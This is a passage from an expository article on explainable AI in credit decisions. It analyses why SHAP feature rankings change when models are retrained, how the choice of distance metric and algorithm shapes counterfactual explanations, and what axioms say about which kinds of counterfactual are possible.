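They show that conflict is unavoidable when two correlated features are interchangeable, meaning that they are equally useful for the prediction and the training procedure treats them alike. Which one the model relies on more is then random, with each order coming up half the time. Strong correlation alone isn't enough. In the breast cancer data, two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48% of comparisons, while two other features with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance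 did so in only 2%.

For rankings to change, training also has to vary in some way. When random sampling was turned off in XGBoost, a widely used program for building tree-based models, 50 different seeds produced identical rankings. Training on different subsets of the data made the rankings unstable again, so a lender that fixes its seed can still get a new ranking when it updates its data.

To see how common such conflicts are, they trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about the order of the two. By this standard, 52 datasets, or 68%, were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest.

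The 68% is the share of datasets with at least one unstable pair of features, not the share of explanations that change. A single pair is enough, even if both features are near the bottom of the ranking. The paper calls the figure a conservative lower bound, since 20 models will often miss a pair that is only slightly above the 10% line. But the test can also flag pairs that are below the line. By the paper's calculation, a pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing it. With 30 such pairs, if they were independent, at least one would cross about 90% of the time. The survey is good evidence that retraining often reorders some features, but not that it usually changes the main ones.

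### From whole datasets to single refusals

The survey and the breast cancer experiments measure a feature's importance by averaging the size of its SHAP values across a dataset, but a refused applicant gets an explanation of one case. Caraker and colleagues argue that rankings for single cases are, on average, at least as unstable as rankings for a whole dataset, because averaging over cases reduces the variation between models.

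That is true of the size of the variation, but whether two features swap places also depends on the gap between their attributions, which averaging can shrink. Suppose income has an attribution of 10 and years in the job an attribution of 1 for half of the applicants, and the reverse for the other half. Both features average 5.5 over the dataset, so a tiny change can reverse their order. For each applicant, however, the gap is 9, so a change that small leaves the main reason the same. Instability over a dataset is therefore a warning that explanations of single refusals may be unstable, but it doesn't prove that they are.

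A simulation in the same paper provides more direct evidence. It generated 10,000 loan applications with eight features, five of which were correlated kinds of income such as salary, bonus and overtime, and trained 25 models. For 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the top reason depended on which model was used. It most often switched between salary and bonus.

This shows that retraining can change the stated reason for many people, but the simulation included five similar features that could easily replace one another. A swap between salary and bonus also matters less to most applicants than one between income and years in the job. In a smaller example with income and debt-to-income ratio, 20% of reasons changed at a correlation of 0.3, none at 0.5 to 0.7, and 28% at 0.9. These figures depend heavily on how close the features are in importance, so they can't serve as estimates for real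 lenders.

On 32,581 real loans from Lending Club, none of the correlated pairs was unstable. The applicant's age and the length of their credit history were correlated at 0.86, but age was about three times as important, so retraining didn't reverse their order. This result again concerns importance over the whole dataset, so features could still have been nearly equal in importance for individual applicants.

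Hwang and colleagues measured how retraining changes the explanations of single cases in real data. On their two small datasets, German Credit and Diabetes, retraining generally changed the explanations more than a new background sample did. On the two large datasets, the new background sample changed them more. Retraining may matter less there because equally good models have less room to differ when there is more data.

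### Why boosted trees tend to pick a favourite

Lenders often use boosted trees, which XGBoost builds one after another, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads propose that this process gives a lasting advantage to a feature that happens to be picked first. If income and years in the job carry nearly the same information, the first tree may pick income by a tiny margin. The remaining errors then make income slightly more likely to be picked again, and over thousands of trees it gets most of the credit for the predictions.

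They tested this on simulated data with 50 features in ten groups of five. The table shows the average rank correlation between the importance rankings from 50 repetitions, where 1 means all the rankings were identical. Each column uses a different correlation between features in the same group.

| Method | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 30 models | 0.972 | 0.958 | 0.952 |
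| One model with about 15,000 trees | 0.955 | 0.938 | 0.927 |
| Average over retrained models | 0.975 | 0.978 | 0.980 |
| DASH | 0.973 | 0.977 | 0.977 |

DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP) averages SHAP values over independently trained models. The full version trains 200 models with varied settings, discards the less accurate ones and keeps up to 30 that use the features in different ways. In these tests it did no better than retraining one model with different seeds and averaging the results, which suggests that independent training matters more than the selection.

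The very large model fits the theory less neatly than the paper suggests. It was already the least stable model when the features were uncorrelated and no near-duplicates could compete, so something else must explain part of its poor result. It also predicted less accurately than the other models. A more direct test supports the theory better. It varied only the number of trees and measured the share of a group's importance that went to its leading feature, although all five features mattered equally. That share rose steadily as trees were added to a single model, but stayed flat in averages over independent models with the same total number of trees.

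On the breast cancer data, DASH raised the rank correlation from 0.376 to 0.925, while plain retraining and averaging reached 0.862. On California house prices, where the single model was already at 0.969, the gain was too small to be statistically significant. Averaging also helps less when features interact, because independently trained models may learn different interactions. In a simulation with interactions and a correlation of 0.9, DASH reached only 0.887, compared with 0.811 for the single model.

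### More samples, ranges and averages

Larger samples reduce sampling error only gradually. For the FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, Hwang and colleagues found that the top three features differed in 49% of pairs of runs with 100 background cases and in 19% with 1,600, which requires sixteen times as many model evaluations. With the sample size kept at 100, a method that picks especially representative cases reduced changes in the top feature from 42.9% to 32.0%.

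Using all the training data removed almost all the variation on Diabetes. On German Credit, the top three features still changed in roughly 9 to 13% of pairs for the neural networks, because the software was also sampling from 65,536 sets of features. For tree-based models, a version of SHAP called TreeSHAP can calculate the values exactly for a given background, without sampling feature sets.

When enough computing isn't available, the explainer can report a range. Hwang and colleagues recommend explaining each case several times and showing how the results vary. For the German applicant with the 94% prediction, five runs gave:

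| Feature | Median attribution | Range | Range of ranks | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1–4 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1–5 | 3 of 5 |
| Loan amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1–6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3–11 | 3 of 5 |
| Length of loan | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2–5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing loans | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2–11 | 1 of 5 |

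The number of existing loans came second in one run and eleventh in another, so near-ties can't explain all the differences between runs. The researchers suggest treating a feature as stable if it makes the top three in at least four of the five runs. No feature does for this applicant, but this is an extreme case. The median applicant in the dataset had three stable features. Five runs are also too few for a firm verdict, because a feature that would make the top three in 70% of all possible runs would pass this test only about half the time.

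Reporting a range shows how much the results vary between runs, which a single list doesn't, and the only added computation is the extra runs. But the applicant can't tell from a range what to do, and a lender with enough computing power for five runs could instead combine them into one larger sample. Separate runs are most useful for checking whether the sample was large enough.

The main remedy for variation from retraining is to average over models. Caraker and colleagues give a rule for how many models this takes. Let Δ be the average difference in importance between two features and σ the standard deviation of this difference from one model to the next. To keep the chance of the wrong order at 5%, one needs about

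M = 2.71 × σ² / Δ²

models. If the difference is half as large as its standard deviation, 11 models are enough. For the two nearly identical tumour measurements it is only 0.15 times as large, and the formula gives about 120. The authors nevertheless report that the order of these two features stopped changing once they averaged 50 models. They had trained only 50, so every average of 50 would contain the same models, and the result says little about what a fresh set would show.

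In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, averaging 25 models reduced changes of order within groups from 18.7% to 3.7%. Ranking two features only if their confidence intervals don't overlap reduced them to 3.1%, but left almost half of the pairs unranked. If two features are interchangeable, adding more models won't reveal a correct order, and the sensible answer is a tie. A lender could say that income and the debt-to-income ratio were jointly the main factors. Reporting a tie gives up completeness, which seems the least harmful of the three properties to lose, since the data don't support a strict order anyway.

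### One model made the decision

Averaging explanations across retrained models makes them more stable, but the average can be wrong about a particular refusal, because the lender used only one model to make it. Suppose that model gives income −8 and years in the job −4 compared with Ann, while a retrained model gives −3 and −9. The averages are −5.5 and −6.5, so the averaged explanation would name years in the job. But in the model that made the decision, income counted twice as much against the applicant as years in the job.

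Both papers largely accept the premise. The impossibility paper notes that a fixed model has a reproducible ranking, and that the instability appears when someone retrains, audits or compares models. In the paper on boosted trees, Caraker and colleagues write that the solution is to "change what is being explained", from one model to a consensus of many. That suits a researcher who wants to know which features predict an illness, or a lender checking whether its training procedure tends to rely on a questionable feature, but not an applicant who wants to know why a particular lender rejected them.

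For that applicant, the lender should explain the model it used, with a background sample large enough that reruns agree. Retraining is a useful separate check. If income is the main reason in 24 of 25 retrained models, its importance probably reflects something in the data. If it is the main reason in only 13, the explanation is still true of the decision, but the model relied on income rather than a similar feature partly by chance, and the next version may weigh the features differently.

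A lender could also avoid the conflict by scoring applicants with the average of 25 models. Because Shapley values are additive, the attributions for that average score are exactly the averages of the 25 separate attributions, as long as all of them use the same background data. The averaged explanation would then describe the decision itself. The lender would have to maintain and run 25 models instead of one, and nearly tied features could still swap ranks if it trained a new set.

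## The distance metric in counterfactual explanations

A model usually accepts many different inputs, so a counterfactual explanation needs a rule for picking one. The usual rule is to report the accepted input nearest to the applicant's own, as measured by the distance metric.

### How the search works

The method that Wachter and colleagues use to find a counterfactual resembles training in reverse. Training keeps the data fixed and adjusts the model's weights until the outputs fit. The search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input. Writing x for the person's actual input, x′ for the altered input, y′ for the desired output and d for the distance, it looks for the x′ that minimises

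λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalizes missing the desired output, and the second penalizes moving away from the person's real values. The number λ sets the weight of the first penalty. If λ is small, x′ stays close to x but misses the target, so the program raises λ and solves the problem again until the output is close enough. The search can also get stuck at an input that is better than nearby inputs but not the best overall, so the program starts from several random inputs and keeps the best result.

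For the distance they suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where the sum runs over all features k. A sum of absolute changes is called an L1 distance. A few extreme values, such as a handful of very rich applicants, hardly affect the median absolute deviation (MAD) that puts the features on one scale. Wachter and colleagues call this metric a sensible first choice, to be refined for the subject and the task.

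Wachter and colleagues also describe the nearest input as the "closest possible world", an idea familiar from David Lewis's work on counterfactuals. Lewis held, roughly, that "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true if C happens in the worlds most similar to ours in which A happens. Wachter and colleagues note that philosophers have long debated how to measure closeness without reaching a consensus, and they leave the question open.

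For Lewis, however, closeness determines whether a counterfactual is true, whereas in the loan example the scoring formula does. "You would have passed with $50,000 more income" and "you would have passed with 2.5 more years in the job" are both true under any metric. The metric only determines which of them the applicant sees. An unsuitable metric is therefore hard to notice, because it doesn't produce false statements.

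### Absolute changes and squared changes

The refused applicant needs 10 more points, which either a $50,000 raise or another 2.5 years in the job would provide. Suppose the MADs are $20,000 for income and 2 years for time in the job. The raise then counts as 2.5 and the extra years as 1.25, so the explanation names years in the job. Now suppose the lender's applicants differ more in income and less in job length, with MADs of $30,000 and 1 year. The raise then counts as 1.67 and the extra years as 2.5, so the explanation names income, even though the applicant and the formula are the same.

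With an L1 distance, each equal step in a feature adds the same amount to the distance. In the first case, changing income by one MAD adds 4 points and changing years by one MAD adds 8, so the closest counterfactual gets all 10 points from years. This is why counterfactuals chosen with an L1 distance tend to change few features.

A sum of squared changes, or squared L2 distance, makes small steps cheap and large steps expensive. A change of 0.1 costs 0.01, while a change of 1 costs 1. It therefore pays to move every useful feature a little. With spreads of $20,000 and 2 years, the nearest change is $10,000 and 2 years together:

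| Change | L1, spreads $20,000 and 2 years | L1, spreads $30,000 and 1 year | Squared, spreads $20,000 and 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 more income | 2.50 | **1.67** | 6.25 |
| 2.5 more years in the job | **1.25** | 2.50 | 1.56 |
| $10,000 and 2 years | 1.50 | 2.33 | **1.25** |

Wachter and colleagues favour L1 because people find an explanation easier to follow when it changes only a few features. That is a good reason to keep explanations short, but it doesn't show that one large change is easier to make than two small ones.

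*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists several of the many other metrics and notes that the choice significantly affects the results. Mahalanobis distance accounts for correlations between features, Gower distance can combine numbers with categories, and others compare people's percentiles.

### One law student, three metrics

To show how much the metric matters, Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average (GPA), law school entrance exam (LSAT) score and race, coded as 0 for white and 1 for black. They then asked what would have to change for a student to get a predicted score of exactly 0, which was average.

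One black student had a GPA of 3.3, an exam score of 28.0 and a predicted score of −0.77. The first three columns of results come from a search that could set race to any number, and the last three from a search that allowed only 0 or 1.

| Metric | GPA | Exam | Race | GPA | Exam | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared changes, not rescaled | 3.5 | 28.1 | −0.3 | 5.3 | 28.9 | 0 |
| Squared changes, rescaled by standard deviation | 3.5 | 39.8 | 0.4 | 3.4 | 33.4 | 0 |
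| Absolute changes, rescaled by MAD | 3.3 | 34.4 | 0.1 | 3.3 | 33.5 | 0 |

Without rescaling, one point of GPA counts as much as one point on the exam, although exam scores vary far more. The search therefore hardly changes the exam score and moves race to −0.3, a meaningless value. If race can't go below 0, the search mainly changes GPA instead, to 5.3, which is above the top of the usual four-point scale. After rescaling by the standard deviation, most of the change apart from race is in the exam score. With the MAD-weighted L1 distance, GPA doesn't change at all.

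The results also depend on how race is coded. Limiting it to values between 0 and 1 would still have allowed meaningless values such as 0.4. The researchers instead ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, then kept the nearer result. The gap of 1 between the two codes is also arbitrary. If the data had used 0 and 10, the distance for a change of race would have been a hundred times as large under the first metric, and the search might not have changed race.

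Dividing by the MAD doesn't reliably solve this. For a feature with only two values, the MAD is zero whenever more than half of the people have the same value. The formula then divides by zero, so somebody has to choose a scale for that feature by hand.

The paper's tables cover five students, two of them black. With race limited to 0 or 1, the counterfactuals under all three metrics changed the race of both black students and of none of the white students. The same network scored all five, so race may still have played a part in the white students' scores. Wachter and colleagues note that a counterfactual that changes race shows that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that the decision was independent of race.

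Five students are enough to show that the metric can change an explanation, though not how often it does. Findings about averages may be less sensitive to the choice of metric. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) studied counterfactuals that language models produce for their own predictions and found a trade-off between changing the prediction and keeping the change to the input small. The trade-off also appeared with both rescaled metrics from the law-school experiment.

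### Why the spread of the data doesn't measure cost

Dividing the change in a feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD) makes the change count as small if people differ a lot in that feature. But differences between people don't show how easily one person can change. For example, applicants' ages vary by decades, but no applicant can become ten years younger.

Barocas and colleagues use two lenders to illustrate the problem. Based on its data, one lender treats $5,000 of annual income as equivalent to a year in the job, while the other treats $10,000 as equivalent to a year. Suppose an applicant could get a loan from either lender with $15,000 more annual income or 2 more years in the job. The first lender counts $15,000 as 3 years, so it tells the applicant to stay in the job longer. The second counts it as 1.5 years, so it tells the same applicant to earn more. Neither lender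 considers the applicant's chances of getting a raise.

Wachter and colleagues defend their metric for one use, helping people check their data for mistakes. When looking for recording errors that could have caused the refusal, it makes sense to treat errors in different features as independent and to look for a few errors rather than many. An L1 distance fits that approach. The defence doesn't extend to advice about what to change, which is the focus of most later research.

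When a counterfactual explanation is meant as advice, Barocas and colleagues think it is sensible to measure distance by how much money, effort or time the change would take. They add that this burden differs from person to person. Someone who would need six months of gruelling work to earn a raise may prefer to wait six months for a longer job record, while someone who needs the money now and can switch to a better-paid job may prefer to raise their income. Researchers have proposed several ways to include this burden in the search for counterfactuals, and each needs information that the model and its training data don't contain.

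### Costs set by experts

In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) measure changes in percentiles of the population. One of their cost functions assigns a higher value to the same percentile increase when it starts from a higher percentile. It divides the share of people above the applicant before the change by the share after it, then takes the logarithm. Moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income halves that share and gives a value of 0.69, while moving from the 50th to the 55th gives only 0.11.

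This seems more realistic than a constant cost per dollar, but it still measures spread. By default it treats moving one percentile in income as just as difficult as moving one percentile in any other feature. Ustun and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that an expert could adjust the weights.

Measuring distance in percentiles can be good enough for comparing models. Ustun and colleagues trained one credit model on people of all ages and another without anyone under 35. They calculated how far young adults would have to move in at least one feature to be accepted. The median was 14 percentiles for the first model and 66 for the second. A gap that large is a reason for concern about the second model, even if percentiles are only a rough guide to effort. However, an individual young adult can't use it to decide which feature to work on.

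Experts also find it hard to put a number on difficulty. *Beyond Individualized Recourse* (2020) therefore asks them only which of two features is harder to change, and calculates costs from the answers with the Bradley-Terry model:

probability that experts judge feature i harder than feature j = e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

Here βᵢ is the cost of changing feature i. The experts' comparisons depend only on the differences between costs, so adding the same amount to every β doesn't affect them, but it can change the recommendation. Suppose changing income costs 2, the loan amount 1 and savings 0.5. Changing the loan amount and savings together costs 1.5, less than changing income alone. If every cost rises by 1, changing the pair costs 3.5 and changing income costs 3, so the recommendation switches to income. The calculation needs a further assumption to fix the starting level of the costs, and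 the experts' answers can't confirm that assumption.

A small test suggests that weighting features by someone else's estimate of how hard they are to change can predict people's choices worse than not weighting them at all. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) showed 20 crowd workers 20 pairs of ways to turn a loan refusal into an approval. In each pair, one option was nearer by unweighted distance, and the other was nearer after the researchers weighted the features by how hard they thought each was to change. Participants chose the weighted option only 36% of the time, less than the 50% expected by chance. The researchers set these weights without lending experts, but the participants' answers suggest that no single set would have worked for everyone. One participant ranked credit score as the second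 easiest of five features to change, and another ranked it as the hardest.

### Costs asked of the applicant

The distance metric can instead be based on the preferences of the person concerned. In a second study, Choudhury and colleagues interviewed 41 people twice. In the first session, participants chose between two options in each of 25 imagined loan refusals, and the researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight each person gave to each feature. In the second session, participants chose the option that was nearer by their own weights over one that was nearer by plain distance 80.2% of the time.

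Participants also had limits beyond which they rejected a change altogether. One said that a raise of more than 20% would require a new job. Such a limit can matter more than the weights. Under the L1 distance with MADs of $30,000 and 1 year, the nearest change for the applicant from the loan example is to earn $50,000 more, which would more than double their income. If their raise is limited to 20%, or $8,000, it adds only 1.6 points, and the nearest change becomes an $8,000 raise and 2.1 more years in the job.

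The study is good evidence that personal weights predict people's choices better than plain distance does. It is less clear whether the weights also measure real effort, because the participants chose between imaginary options and didn't have to carry any of them out. The researchers found many of the participants through student mailing lists and personal contacts. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) explains that a better test is hard to arrange because it would need people who feel unfairly treated by a real decision about their own lives.

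Other studies also give little support for using distance as a stand-in for what people want. Choudhury and colleagues report that *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* (Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima, 2024) found no correlation between people's willingness to accept a recommendation and the size of the change or the number of features it involved.

Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, had 167 people rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Across all three topics, the size of the change and the number of changed features each had at most a negligible correlation with the ratings. Within individual topics, the researchers concluded that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms and more comprehensive explanations for obesity. The best mark on their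 scale was 1, so this conclusion is correct only if they reversed the scale before calculating the correlations. With 25 to 30 explanations per topic, the study could reliably detect only large effects.

Asking people what they could change assumes that they know and are willing to say. Barocas and colleagues doubt that they know, because applicants may be unable to list every constraint that matters. In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) assume that people answer truthfully, reasoning that a false answer would only get them worse advice. That seems right if the answers are used only for advice. But a lender could also learn something about risk from an applicant who says that their income can't rise, and an applicant who suspects this has a reason not to say so.

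In experiments by Budde and colleagues, ruling out features that a person can't change made it considerably harder to find a recommendation that would reverse the decision and still describe a realistic person. It also revealed differences between social groups in how much effort the recommendations required and how realistic they were, which a metric hides if it assumes everyone can change the same features.

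In *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse*, Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026) write that nobody had seriously benchmarked even the commonly used cost functions before, either by computation or with people.

### Limits to features that people can change

A more modest approach keeps the distance metric and restricts the search. Ustun and colleagues criticise Wachter's method because it can recommend changes that people can't make, as it did with the law students' race. Their own search allows only listed changes, so age and marital status might stay fixed, and a person could gain a doctorate but not lose one. For models that are weighted sums, the search finds the smallest permitted change that would alter the decision or proves that none exists.

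That proof is reliable only if the list is accurate. If income has no upper limit, everyone can be accepted under almost any model that uses it, even if some people would have to raise their income from $50,000 to $1 million. If the limit is too low, the program wrongly reports that some people have no way to get the loan.

A list of changeable features can also allow changes that nobody should recommend. In one experiment, Ustun and colleagues treated every feature as changeable except age and the number of dependents. For a 28-year-old applicant, the changes listed as ways to get approved included being 60 to 89 days late on a payment once instead of never. The applicant could make that change, and it would apparently have improved their chance of approval under the model. To prevent such advice, somebody has to decide in advance which directions of change are sensible, or fix the model.

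### Causal models

Changing one feature often changes others. If the applicant finds a new job that pays $90,000, they gain the recommended $50,000 of income but start again with 0 years in the job, so their score falls from 20 to 18. If they stay and get a $5,000 raise each year, they reach 30 points after 2 years, compared with 2.5 years without the raises. Barocas and colleagues use the same two examples, a new job and a raise, to argue that features don't correspond neatly to actions.

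Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, propose searching for the cheapest action instead of the nearest input. For this they need a causal model, a set of equations that describe how each feature depends on the others. In their example, a lender approves a loan if

salary + 5 × bank balance ≥ $225,000

Suppose a loan requires that salary plus five times the bank balance reach $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 has a total of $200,000. Changing one feature at a time, they would need $25,000 more in salary or $5,000 more in the bank. But if people save 30% of their salary, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to the balance, and $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 is $225,000. This outcome can look farther away because two features change, even though the applicant has to take only one action.

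The causal model also shows that some features can change only indirectly. A credit score, for example, changes only when something else does, such as savings. A simple list of changeable features doesn't capture this distinction.

On German credit data, the standard method advised a 32-year-old man to wait six years and apply again, while the causal method advised him to wait one year and borrow $800 less. For 50 refused people, the standard recommendations required on average 39% more effort than the causal ones with one kind of model and 65% more with another. The direction of this result was certain, because the causal method looks for the recommendation that minimizes the same measure of effort the researchers used in the comparison. The experiment therefore shows only the size of the difference, which depends on the researchers having the right causal equations.

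The recommended action also depends on the cost function. Karimi and colleagues divide each absolute change by the feature's range in the data, then add up the results. Their method corrects how an action's effects are predicted, but it still measures effort by the spread of the data. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) also treats defining cost as a difficult problem.

The true causal equations are rarely known, and collecting more data may not help. In *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) construct two causal models that agree on all possible observations and the result of every experiment, but predict different values of one feature for the same person after the same action. The researchers conclude that without knowing the true equations, nobody can in general guarantee that an action that affects other features will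 reverse the decision.

They therefore aim for actions that will probably work and leave a margin for error. Choosing these actions still requires knowing which features influence which. Wachter and colleagues avoided causal models because they are hard to build and to explain to the public. But telling an applicant to change one feature while everything else stays the same also assumes that the change won't affect the other features, which can be false, as in the example of the new job.

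### When an easy change hides a fixed trait

All these improvements make an explanation more likely to name something the applicant can change, which can be a disadvantage for someone who wants to know why the lender refused them. Suppose the lender takes 10 points off the score of anyone over 60. An applicant aged 62 earns $70,000 and has 4 years in the job. Without the deduction they would have 30 points and get the loan, but with it they have 20 and are refused. A search limited to changeable features tells them that 2.5 more years in the job would have been enough. This is true, but it doesn't show that someone aged 60 or under with the same income and time in the job would have got the loan.

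Barocas and colleagues warn that counterfactuals can in this way conceal that a decision depended largely on characteristics such as race, and lead people to believe that the outcome was under their control. An explanation meant to justify a decision or help someone contest it may need to name the features that are hardest to change. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) also argue in *Explanation Hacking* that the trend towards feasible and actionable explanations has ethical downsides.

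The law-school experiment suggests a partial remedy. The search had to set race to 0 or 1 but could still change it, which revealed the dependence on race. A lender could likewise run one search that holds fixed traits constant, to find advice, and another that lets them vary, to check for dependence. The second search should also try changing each fixed trait by itself, because the nearest counterfactual can leave out a trait that mattered. For the 62-year-old, changing only the age to 59 raises the score from 20 to 30.

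## Many valid counterfactuals for one decision

The refused applicant in the loan example can make up the missing 10 points with more income, more years in the job, or any mix of the two. Each of these changes, and any larger one, correctly completes the sentence "You would have got the loan if...". Ruling out unnecessary changes shortens the list but usually leaves more than one.

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, listed all the explanations that remain in a more realistic case. They trained a model with 12 features on 71,938 Lending Club loans and simulated a lender that refuses anyone whose predicted probability of default is above 23%. A set of features counted as an explanation if replacing all of them with their averages reversed the decision and replacing only some of them didn't. One refused applicant had six explanations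 and another had fifteen. The only explanation the two applicants shared was that the loan was too large.

These counts depend on how the dataset splits an applicant's information into features. The top and bottom of each applicant's credit score range were separate features, though nobody can raise one without the other. Loan amount and monthly instalment were also separate, though the amount determined the instalment because every loan ran for three years at 13% interest. If the features in each pair have to change together, the six explanations fall to four and the fifteen to three. In theory, a single refusal could have 924 explanations if the lender approved anyone who improved any six of the 12 features.

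### Why algorithms return different ones

The designers of an algorithm have to choose its aims as well as a distance metric. Besides a small change, they may want few changed features (sparsity) or an altered input that resembles real people (plausibility). These aims often conflict. Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations*, observe that researchers usually justify the aims they choose but rarely how they combine them. Some weigh the aims against each other in one formula, and others rank them by priority.

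Two algorithms that both aim for a small distance and few changed features can give different counterfactuals if they prioritise those aims differently. Under the squared distance with spreads of $20,000 and 2 years, the applicant's nearest accepted input has $10,000 more income and 2 more years in the job. An algorithm that minimises distance first, and then reverses any change not needed for acceptance, reports both features, because the applicant would be refused if either change were reversed. An algorithm that puts sparsity first changes only the time in the job, adding 2.5 years.

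The search procedure also affects which counterfactual is returned. Some algorithms follow the model's gradient, some combine and select candidates over many rounds, and some add one change at a time. Others start from a real person whom the model accepts. If they return that person's data unchanged, the explanation tends to name many features, since two real people usually differ in most respects. Some algorithms also involve random steps, so a lender can rerun them until it gets an explanation it likes.

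### One credit refusal, many explanations

Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, explained the refusal of one applicant in the Australian Credit dataset, which has 14 features. They write that they used ten algorithms, but their table lists these nine:

| Algorithm | Features changed | Number |
|---|---|---|
| SEDC | Bank account | 1 |
| DiCE | Other investments | 1 |
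| CBR | Bank account, time at residence | 2 |
| NICE, for sparsity | Time at residence, job status, time in employment, savings | 4 |
| NICE, for closeness | The same four, and age | 5 |
| NICE, for plausibility | Age, time at residence, time in employment, savings, home status, occupation, housing expense | 7 |
| NICE, nearest real case | The same seven, and job status | 8 |
| WIT | All features, including sex | 14 |
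| GeCo | No counterfactual found | – |

SEDC's counterfactual shows that a bank account alone would have reversed the decision, so CBR's change in time at residence was unnecessary. WIT and the last version of NICE both return the nearest accepted person in the training data, but their results differ, presumably because they measure distance differently. WIT also changed the applicant's age from 16 to 278, so the numbers in this dataset are evidently codes.

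Goethals and colleagues conclude that a lender could get any feature into the explanation by switching algorithms. In this example, that is true only because of WIT, since the other explanations never mention sex, time at the bank, liability or account reference. Leaving a feature out is easier, because the SEDC and DiCE explanations share no features and the lender can choose whichever one omits it. WIT's explanation doesn't prove that the applicant's sex mattered, because it also includes the bank account, which was enough by itself to change the decision.

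### Ten algorithms on 40 datasets

A larger comparison suggests that this applicant is not unusual. Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and a neural network on each of 40 datasets. They then explained 200 cases per model with ten algorithms. For each case they calculated the share of features that at least one explanation left out, which a lender could avoid mentioning, and the share that at least one explanation included, which it could choose to mention. The averages for the random forests were as follows, and those for the neural networks were within two percentage points:

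| Algorithms | Features a lender could avoid | Features a lender could mention |
|---|---|---|
| Four that aim only for closeness or sparsity | 97.0% | 37.4% |
| Six that also aim for plausibility | 98.6% | 57.5% |
| All ten | 99.6% | 62.1% |

The figures in the first column are less alarming than they look, because an explanation that names 2 of 20 features already leaves out 90% of them, and most of the omitted features may hardly matter to the model. The 99.6% would mean more if it covered only features that had influenced the decision. Still, on the German and Australian credit data the figure was 100% for both kinds of model, so there was hardly ever a feature that all the algorithms changed.

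The second column depends heavily on algorithms that change many features at once. GeCo changed about 74% of the features on average, more than the 62.1% for all ten algorithms combined, which suggests that GeCo often found no counterfactual, as with the Australian applicant. The share varied from about 20% on a chess dataset to 100% on several others, and was about 60% on the German credit data. Inserting a particular feature is therefore much less certain to work than leaving one out.

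### Properties that cannot hold together

One might hope to find the right kind of counterfactual by writing down what a good one must be like. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, tried this with nine properties, or axioms:

- **Success:** every case gets at least one explanation.
- **Non-triviality:** no explanation is empty.
- **Equivalence:** cases with the same outcome get the same explanations.
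- **Feasibility:** an explanation names only values that the case has.
- **Coreness:** it names only values that every case with this outcome has.
- **Sceptical validity:** changing all the named values, and nothing else, always changes the outcome, whatever the new values are.
- **Novelty:** it names only values that the case lacks.
- **Strong validity:** no case with the named values has the original outcome.
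- **Weak validity:** giving the case the named values changes its outcome.

They prove that seven combinations are impossible, and success is part of all seven. An explainer that always has an answer can't also have any of these sets of properties:

1. Non-triviality and coreness.
2. Feasibility and sceptical validity.
3. Feasibility and weak validity.
4. Novelty and strong validity.
5. Non-triviality, feasibility and novelty.
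6. Non-triviality, equivalence and feasibility.
7. Non-triviality, equivalence and novelty.

Some of these are easy to see. For instance, an explanation can't name only values that the case has and only values that it lacks, unless it is empty. Others are clearer from an example. Amgoud and Cooper imagine a model that decides where to take a friend, based on the temperature and the friend's favourite activity:

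| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | Beach | Beach | Beach |
| Mild | Mountain | Cinema | Cinema |
| Freezing | Cinema | Cinema | Mountain |

The cinema cases have no temperature or activity in common, so an explainer that satisfies both coreness and non-triviality cannot give any explanation for a cinema trip.

The properties that can hold together lead to five types of counterfactual:

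| Type | What it names | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | Values that every case with this outcome has | Beach: "hot" |
| Local necessary reason | Values of this case that can't change without changing the outcome | Mild and climbing: "mild", or "climbing" |
| Global sufficient reason | Values that never occur with this outcome | Mountain: "hot", or "reading" |
| Sceptical sufficient reason | The same, but only values that this case lacks | Freezing and reading: "hot" |
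| Credulous sufficient reason | New values that change the outcome if the rest of the case stays the same | Freezing and reading: "hot", or "skiing" |

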